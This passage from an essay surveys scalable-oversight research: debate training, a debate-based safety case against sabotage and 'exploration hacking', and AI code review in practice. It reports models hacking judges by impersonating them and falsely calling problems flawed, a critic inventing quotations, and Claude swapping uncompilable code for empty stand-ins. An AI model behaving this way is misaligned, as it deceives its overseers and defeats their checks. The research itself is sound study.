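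The test also covers only flaws that somebody thought to plant, and training may lead the model to produce others. A critic that passes the test before training would therefore need to pass it again on answers from the trained model.

### Training debaters to win

If training teaches debaters to exploit the judge, the judge should become less accurate as the debaters improve. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) tested this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, using questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on people's verdicts. Without that training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72 per cent of the time, though the consultant was right only half the time.

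The debaters were copies of a much smaller model, Llama 3 8B. The model first learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4, then debated itself. At each turn it wrote two speeches, and the debate continued separately from each one until the judge gave a verdict. The model learned to prefer the speech that led to greater confidence in its side. The researchers did this in two rounds, each with about 7,500 pairs of speeches, without giving the debaters the correct answers. They trained consultants in the same way, but without an opponent.

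Training made both the debater and the consultant more persuasive. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31 to 67 per cent, and the share of verdicts in the consultant's favour rose from 36 to 50 per cent. Judge accuracy rose by 4 percentage points with the better debaters, a small but statistically very clear gain, and didn't change measurably with the better consultants.

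The trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as it had before training. The consultant seemed to quote less, though that result was barely significant, and 98 per cent of the quoted material in its second speech repeated the first. Arnesen and colleagues then replaced the judge with GPT-4o. The debaters that had won most often with the first judge also won most often with GPT-4o, but the ranking of the consultants was much less consistent between the two judges. This suggests that the consultants had partly learned the first judge's particular weaknesses.

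Most of the benefit of debate in this experiment came from hearing both sides, and refutation, which the theory relies on, contributed little. Across all stages of training, judges were right 68 per cent of the time with one consultant, 75 per cent when they read two consultants side by side who had not seen each other's arguments, and 77 per cent with a debate. Judges were also as accurate after one-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, as after two-turn debates.

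The experimenters assigned the answers, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate training makes a model answer more accurately. Julian Michael pointed out this gap the same year in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. He said that researchers had shown higher accuracy for the supervisor, whereas the aim is to train more accurate models.

### Better labels from a critic

For that to happen, the verdicts must be accurate enough to learn from, and they must stay accurate while the model learns. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) examined the first condition in detail but did not train any model on the verdicts.

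A strong model, the proposer, answers a question. A critic, another copy of the same model, reads the answer and either agrees or disagrees with it. Each then makes two speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. Neither model has to defend a position it disagrees with, and the judge sees the whole problem and answer. In the comparison condition, the proposer defends its answer without a critic.

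The researchers used 976 programming problems with hidden tests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out a rule from example grids and applying it to a new grid. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers. If 70 per cent of the answers are correct, accepting all of them gives 70 per cent accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 41 out of 100, because it identifies none of the wrong ones.

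| Proposer and critic (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Task | Gain from adding a critic | Judge did its own checking, without critic / with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Code | 14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% / 100% |
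| gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | Code | 1.4 points, not significant | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | Code | None | 67% / 53% |

The last column gives the share of sampled correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem instead of only summarising what the others had said.

In the first pair, the judge scored 66 when it saw only the answer, 69 when the proposer also defended it, and 83 when a critic took part. Part of the gain from adding a critic came from the judge's instructions, which told it to be sceptical of a proposer's defence and made its verdicts worse when there was no critic. With simpler instructions, it scored 77 without a critic and 85 with one, so 7 points is a fairer estimate of the gain.

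In all three successful pairs, the critic mainly reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and hardly changed the share of correct answers that the judge rejected. Reducing accepted mistakes is the more useful improvement for training, because the model is rewarded for each one.

Debate failed in the other two pairs because the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong answer. As the table shows, these judges also checked less often when they had a critic, and they tended to report its objections as just another opinion. Replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't help either, and it did harm with the weakest judge. In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added a mathematics task and gave a simpler description of the pattern, that the judge must have a minimum level of ability.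 Five pairs of models are too few to tell these explanations apart.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Later speeches changed between 1 and 6 per cent of the verdicts in the successful pairs and made no measurable difference to the scores, so a developer could save money by leaving them out. After hearing the critic, the judges scored within about 3 points of it, so in effect they had adopted its opinion. This was safe because the critic had no reason to mislead them, but in debate training a critic is rewarded for getting answers rejected, which could give it a reason to mislead.

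### Optimising an answer against the judge

*Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) approximated that pressure without training. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500 per question. A weaker judge scored every combination. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the proposer submitted the solution the judge rated best out of 10 or 20, and the critic chose its critique the same way.

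On programming problems, choosing the solution the judge liked best made the proposer win more often and answer less accurately. Adding a critic removed this effect, and a reply to the critic raised accuracy further. On formal mathematics, a critic also helped, but the replies made the answers worse. Selecting the most effective critiques made no clear difference on any task, so an ordinary critic seemed to do as well as an optimised one. The main analysis covered only 28 questions, and Arcadia Alignment says its method can't detect small gains of this kind.

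*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, August 2026) reports the experiment closest to debate's intended use. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using verdicts from the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Flash Lite, the judge, solved about two thirds of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. Rohin Shah, who had hoped that debate could supply a reward signal that a model can't hack, is a co-author.

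In the simplest condition, the model wrote a solution and the judge considered it eight times. If the judge accepted it six times, the reward was 0.75. In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic, Bob, who wrote a short critique of the solution before the judge saw it. If the solver, Alice, received 0.75, Bob received 0.25. For comparison, the researchers trained a model directly on the correct answers.

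| Reward signal | Highest accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while the reward keeps rising |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy holds |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy holds |

Debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge and the answer key, but that is only 2 percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider the last column more important. A developer would need an answer key to know when training had reached its peak and stop there.

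The model that faced the judge alone learned crude tricks, such as declaring problems flawed, adopting an authoritative tone and inserting comments that impersonated the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained these comments. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When there was also a critic, the judge kept checking solutions step by step. Alice still skipped steps and occasionally called a problem flawed, but Bob could point that out.

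### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic can hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew longer until they won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues think this is the default result of debate training. They prevented it by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, which may be too few to explain a subtle error.

In some runs the researchers told Bob to be honest and confirm correct solutions. He often did so at first, but his reward depended on the judge rejecting them, and by the end of training he rarely conceded anything. He pointed out real gaps in the reasoning, but also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers.

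The researchers then weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning before it answered and limiting it to 50 words. Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply raised her accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and a single critique, although her replies were full of capital letters and accusations. So an extra round can help in training if the judge is weak enough, even though it made no difference in the May study.

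Alice improved even under such a judge. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which solutions also became more accurate even as the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. This is probably because training depends on which solutions receive more reward than others. Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct, and a judge swayed by the critic accepts 20 per cent of the correct ones and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. Only 35 of its verdicts are right, but a correct solution still receives four times as much reward on average as a wrong one. Such verdicts can train a solver, even though an editor could not rely on them to decide about a single manuscript.

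The team also trained Bob separately, using the correct answers. Bob learned to do well when rewarded for saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The model could recognise errors that it couldn't get the judge to see, which may be one reason why debate did not reach the accuracy that the answer key produced.

The evidence conflicts on whether the critic needs training at all. In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, using a critic that stayed fixed during training gave results similar to or worse than using no critic, while Arcadia Alignment saw no clear benefit from optimising the critic. Training probably puts far more pressure on the judge than choosing the best of 20 solutions does, so I expect the flaws a fixed critic misses to matter more in training.

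Debate training also takes longer. The team had to cut each learning step to a quarter of its size to keep training stable with two players, and only half of each batch taught the model to solve problems. The experiment covers one subject. It counts a solution as correct if the final answer is right, even if the reasoning is wrong. That makes the judge's task harder than in an ideal debate, because a mistake in Alice's argument doesn't prove her answer wrong, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself.

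Training on a harder protocol, prover-estimator debate, has so far gone badly. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models to play the prover and the estimator on questions about long stories. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or into uninformative play, rather than converging on honest strategies. Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's theoretical incentives don't reliably translate into strategies that models can learn through training. That may be true, but their models had only about a billion parameters, and the untrained estimator sometimes failed to state a valid probability. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what a capable model would learn.

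### Whether AI can vouch for AI

In *Quick thoughts on "scalable oversight" / "super-human feedback" research*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger raises a more basic objection, that the case for such methods tends to be circular. He paraphrases it as "this system is safe because the system we used as an assistant was safe". Like a proof by induction, this argument needs a first case, an assistant that people have good reason to trust, and he thinks nobody has built one. He would rather train AI systems to do simpler things that people can judge without AI help. Where developers use AI-assisted judgement, he suggests deploying a system only if unaided people also conclude that it is safe.

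Recursive reward modelling, as Leike describes it, offers a candidate for the first case because people train the first assistant only on tasks they can evaluate themselves. If an assistant says that an input will crash a program, a programmer can run the program on that input. But she can't confirm that the assistant has reported every bug, and Leike concedes that it quickly becomes hard to know when to trust the assistant. A system might also recognise which tasks are too hard for anyone to check and behave well only on the others.

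In debate, by contrast, the judge doesn't have to trust either debater. When someone asked Michael whether rewarding debaters for winning would teach them to lie and manipulate, he replied that the judge has to rely on the other debater to expose it. Alice's critic gains from finding her mistakes, so he doesn't need good character to be useful. This works only if the two don't collude, they are about equally able, and the judge can recognise a lie once someone has pointed it out.

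The Google DeepMind experiment gives this answer some support. In one test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. She did so at first, and once revealed that she was "supposed to give a wrong answer", but training with the reward soon led her to ignore the instruction, and she reached about the same accuracy as without it. With the weakened judge, this happened even when the researchers had also told Bob to mislead the judge. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, since a model that had learned bad aims in training might give them up less easily. Alice also dropped the instruction when she had no critic, so much of the effect was due to the reward.

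The same experiment supports Krueger on other points. Opposed incentives didn't make Bob honest, and they protected the judge only after the researchers had found a suitable word limit. The researchers could tell whether a version of the game worked because they had the correct answers. A developer training a model to plan research would have no answer key, and would have to assume that rules chosen for mathematics also work for research planning. The judge was an AI model too. Kenton and colleagues think that having last year's model judge this year's is a realistic way to develop AI. This removes the need to trust the debaters, but somebody still has to establish that last year's model is a fair judge.

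## From a reliable verdict to a safe deployment

Before deploying an AI system, a developer whose procedure gives correct verdicts still needs reason to expect that the system will keep behaving as it did in training, and that its remaining mistakes won't do serious damage. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute worked out what this would require. A safety case sets out a developer's reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe in its intended use. Theirs is only a sketch, and it leaves some of the evidence blank because nobody has it yet.

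### A research agent in a sealed datacentre

The sketch concerns a model, somewhat more capable than people, that does AI research inside an AI company. One copy answers developers' questions and can't run code. Another works as an agent in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send the agent a research question and let it run for about 12 hours, enough for it to do one or two weeks of human work. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgements. They look most closely at the danger of sabotage, such as a paper with false results.

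The plan has four steps:

1. The developers choose a setting in which a few mistakes can't do much harm.
2. They train the model through debate until neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy. A proof should show that debaters at this point mostly give honest answers.
3. They gather evidence that the model did not hold back during training.
4. They keep training it while it works. Debaters argue over each action the agent takes, and the developers regularly update the model on the verdicts.

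The finished paper gets a stricter check. A separately trained version of the model debates it several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate had an independent 20 per cent chance of passing a false paper, five debates would reduce the risk to about 0.03 per cent. But if the paper contains a kind of argument that the judge always wrongly accepts, it will pass all five.

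### Low stakes and the error bound

Paul Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if a few decisions can do only a little damage. In the formal version that Buhl and colleagues use, ρ is the most damage one decision can do, and k is the number of decisions the model makes before the developers retrain it. The setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. An assistant that drafts routine analyses could meet this definition, but an agent that could destroy a company's records in one step would not, however often the developers retrained it.

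With a perfect reward signal, the model's total loss over T decisions, compared with that of a model that always did what the developers wanted, grows no faster than

*ρ × k × √T.*

Suppose a bad decision costs at most $10 and the developers retrain after every 100 decisions. If we ignore a constant that the formula doesn't specify, the bound after a million decisions is 10 × 100 × 1,000, or $1 million, which is $1 per decision. After 100 million decisions it is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. Retraining ten times as often would cut both bounds to a tenth.

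A real reward signal will miss some errors. Buhl and colleagues add a second term, ρε′T, to account for the fraction ε′ of the model's outputs that are still wrong after debate training. An error rate of 1 per cent adds another 10 cents per decision, and further training on the same flawed signal doesn't reduce this amount.

These calculations treat each mistake as a separate loss, but a saboteur might need several bad actions that work together. Buhl and colleagues therefore make the worst-case assumption that every remaining error is a deliberate move by a skilled adversary, and ask how many such moves successful sabotage would take. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions per run and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of being bad, so that a run contains five bad actions on average. If errors occur independently and sabotage takes 20 bad actions, fewer than one run in a million will contain enough,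 but if it takes only five, more than half will.

The result depends heavily on independence between runs. Without it, an average of five bad actions per run guarantees only that at most a quarter of runs contain 20 or more, because a model could behave perfectly in three runs and take 20 bad actions in the fourth. Buhl and colleagues say their argument fails if separate runs can coordinate, which is why the developers reset the datacentre each time. They also recognise that a reset may not be enough, since copies of one model might act alike without communicating. For example, every copy might sabotage research on one particular subject and do honest work on everything else.

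### What a correct verdict leaves open

Training can reinforce a strategy only if the model tries it. Suppose Bob, the critic in a debate, could raise a good objection to a certain kind of sabotage but never does, so that training can't reinforce it. The judge may decide every debate sensibly on the arguments she hears, and scores may level off as if training had finished, but sabotage by Bob's opponent, Alice, goes unpunished. Buhl and colleagues call this deliberate underperformance "exploration hacking".

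Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect whether a model is holding back. Developers could freeze Alice and train Bob further to beat her. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she was already playing as well as she could, but the test shows little if Bob also holds back. Developers could instead take many attempts from a model they trust and measure the reward the best ones earn, although a weaker model can give only a lower limit on what the stronger one could achieve. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get a robust guarantee, and expect to need new methods that examine the inside of the model. They still prefer this problem to detecting scheming in general, because "is the model giving up reward?" is a more precise question than "is the model scheming?". That advantage disappears if the reward signal is bad, since a model that explores more will then find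 more ways to exploit the signal.

Systematic errors by human judges are just as serious, because the model will learn to exploit them. In the sketch, a model imitates the human judges, and it may also imitate them wrongly, perhaps deliberately. Developers could compare human verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but good judgement there may not carry over to AI research. In subjects without known answers, they can look for familiar biases but will miss others. Buhl and colleagues expect fewer moral and emotional biases in AI research than elsewhere, but still expect failures of reasoning. They consider good human input one of the hardest parts of the argument.

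The proof in the second step doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't compare debate with the truth directly. It compares debate with an impossibly expensive process in which judges consider every argument and counterargument. The developers still need reasons to believe that this process would give the right answer, and it might not:

- An experienced researcher may know which experiment is worth running without being able to defend the choice step by step.
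- A debater may use one word in two senses in different branches of an argument. Cross-examination is meant to catch this, but the prover-estimator debate that the sketch uses does not.
- A paper may contain only true statements and still mislead its readers.

The theorem also requires that small errors don't reverse the conclusion. According to Buhl and colleagues, their procedure gives no answer when this condition fails, which is safe but not useful. Even if all this works, the model still has to learn the honest strategy in training, and the small models that Guan and Hou trained did not learn it.

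Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". For high-stakes uses it fails outright, because retraining the model after a disaster comes too late. One of their hopes is to run debates on many possible actions before the agent takes any of them, but they are far from confident that this would be enough.

### More code and less reading

Companies already use large amounts of AI-written software without an argument of this kind. Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before anyone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this practice at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers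 and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The company roughly reached its goal in the tenth month, and by the end it labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-written. Their total number had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by handing review over to AI:

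| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Developers merged about the same share of pull requests as before. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, the author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same body of code.

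He and colleagues reasonably take the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. If human reviewers had been stopping many badly broken changes and the AI reviewers had let them through, reverts should have risen.

But it doesn't show that the new form of review is as good as the old one. A team reverts a change only after someone notices a problem and traces it to that change, and a hidden security flaw or badly organised code may cause no visible trouble for years. Rare faults also barely affect the revert rate. Suppose one change in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, and human reviewers used to catch half of them. If review now caught none, the revert rate would rise by only 0.05 percentage points, even if the team later found and reverted every flawed change.

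Developers can also repair a faulty change without reverting it. At this company, bug fixes per developer grew to 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests in general. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixes addressed old faults or faults in the new AI-written code. The flat merge rate is even weaker evidence, because the company had changed how it decides what gets merged.

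Results elsewhere are mixed. He and colleagues found that AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer than others to get from the first human review to merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes written by AI agents were merged faster than human ones, though those from four of the five agents drew more comments. It suggests that people may give agents smaller and better-defined tasks. In the open-source projects that *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without any explicit review. Using AI to review code doesn't seem to solve the problem of having too much to review. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand changes or guide their review, but those who used it for review still had difficulty with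 the volume. This is only a correlation, and developers with too much to review may be more likely to turn to AI.

### Tests in place of reading

Reviewers can read less if they have good tests. In May 2026, for example, Jarred Sumner used a pre-release Claude model to translate Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into another, Rust. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the translation took 11 days. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the resulting pull request added more than a million lines. Someone reading 400 lines an hour would need over a year of full-time work to read it.

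Bun already had a large collection of tests that made more than a million individual checks. The tests were written in a third language, so they could run on both versions. Before merging the translation, Sumner required every test to pass on all six supported platforms and confirmed that none had been skipped. At least two other copies of Claude also reviewed each piece of new code. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to find reasons it was wrong. One bug they caught, in code that compiled and looked plausible, would have made the program release the same memory twice.

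The process needed supervision. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. It also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds, until he told the reviewers to reject any code that needed such a comment.

Sumner reports 19 known regressions, things that worked before the translation and broke afterwards, and says the team has fixed them all. In one case, Rust left a necessary step out of the version that users receive but kept it in the version that developers use to look for bugs. But the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Willison (2026) found signs of the Rust code in his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which supports Sumner's statement that the translation is already in wide use.

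This is impressive, but Sumner is not neutral, since he works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. He also read much of the new code side by side with the old, so tests replaced only part of the reading. The task was unusually well suited to testing because the new program had to match the old one's behaviour. A new feature has no earlier version to compare with, and if one model writes both the feature and its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both.

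Tests also cover only the inputs somebody chose. After the merge, Sumner's team began generating inputs automatically for the parts of Bun that interpret code and data files. About 100 billion runs led to around 15 further fixes. The team also went through 11 rounds of AI security review.

### AI reviewers at AI companies

OpenAI relies on AI to review its own code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz said that an AI model reviews every internal pull request and that about 80 per cent of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. That is encouraging, but the reactions don't measure how many faults the reviewer missed. The reviewer and the code writer are part of the same model, so they may well overlook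 the same faults. Trębacz also warned that developers may rely on the reviewer too much.

OpenAI has since extended the idea from code to actions. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues describe a separate agent that, in place of the user, approves or rejects certain actions by a coding agent.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) says there is "no documented case" of leading AI companies using scalable oversight protocols in production. OpenAI's code review is such a case in a broad sense, and Trębacz herself calls it "scalable oversight in practice", but it is closer to the critics that help people find flaws than to debate. Google DeepMind has trained a model through debate, but only as an experiment.

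So the claim is plausible if it means debate and the other procedures with theoretical guarantees. But it covers only what companies have published, which isn't everything about how they train and check their models. The figures they publish often don't show how the work was checked. Anthropic, for instance, reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development work as of August 2026. Bodkin and colleagues point out that under Anthropic's definition a person supervises this work and approves the results, but doesn't have to understand them.

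### Auditing what people understand

Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output will probably overwhelm human oversight long before individual outputs become impossible for experts to understand, a view close to Shlegeris's. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They examined AI-related open-source projects from 224 organisations and found that, between early 2024 and June 2026, human comments per thousand lines fell by 64 per cent for changes with detectable AI use and by 54 per cent for other changes. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention, though larger pull requests could explain part of the fall.

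Their remedy is the comprehension audit, in which the people responsible for a piece of AI research must show that they understand it. Independent auditors choose an experiment, a change to a training method or some other substantial contribution. They study it, then call a meeting at short notice so the team has little time to cram. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions.

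The team must have someone who understands each important part of the contribution, but no one has to understand all of it. The team doesn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does, because often no one in the field can. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the contribution until the team fills the gap. After repeated failures, the company may withdraw earlier releases, but it doesn't punish individuals.

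The auditors would examine only a sample. If a fraction f of contributions would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

*1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.*

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If 5 per cent would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Audits are therefore much better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding a single team that has lost track of its work.

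No company has tried the scheme, so nobody knows how much it would cost or whether auditors would grade consistently. It also doesn't test whether the work is correct, since a team may overlook an error in an experiment it understands well, or get a correct result while understanding very little. The Bun translation might do quite well in an audit, because it kept the structure of the old program, which its developers already knew.

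### What each check can cover

| Check | Suitable outputs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Programs whose correct behaviour somebody can specify | Situations that nobody tested |
| Machine-checked proofs | Mathematics, and programs with a formal specification | A formal statement that doesn't say what people meant |
| AI reviewers | Almost any text or code | Faults that the writer and reviewer both overlook, and persuasive mistakes |
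| Human spot checks | Anything a specialist can judge with enough time | Rare faults, and problems outside the sample |
| Comprehension audits (proposed) | Work for which identifiable people are responsible | Errors that the team and the auditors both fail to notice |

A persuasive explanation can't change the verdict of a test or a machine-checked proof. Once somebody has written the tests or the formal statement, checking more outputs takes little human time. But the person who writes them has to know exactly what a correct output would be. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts showed that even mathematicians often have to work without a machine-checked version of a proof.

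The research paper in the safety-case sketch would be harder to check. A company could rerun the paper's code and compare the numbers, and a computer might be able to check any proofs. Neither check would show whether the experiment was a fair test of the idea or whether the results support the conclusion. For those questions, the company would have to rely on AI reviewers, whose mistakes may be systematic, and on specialists, who could read only a few of the papers.
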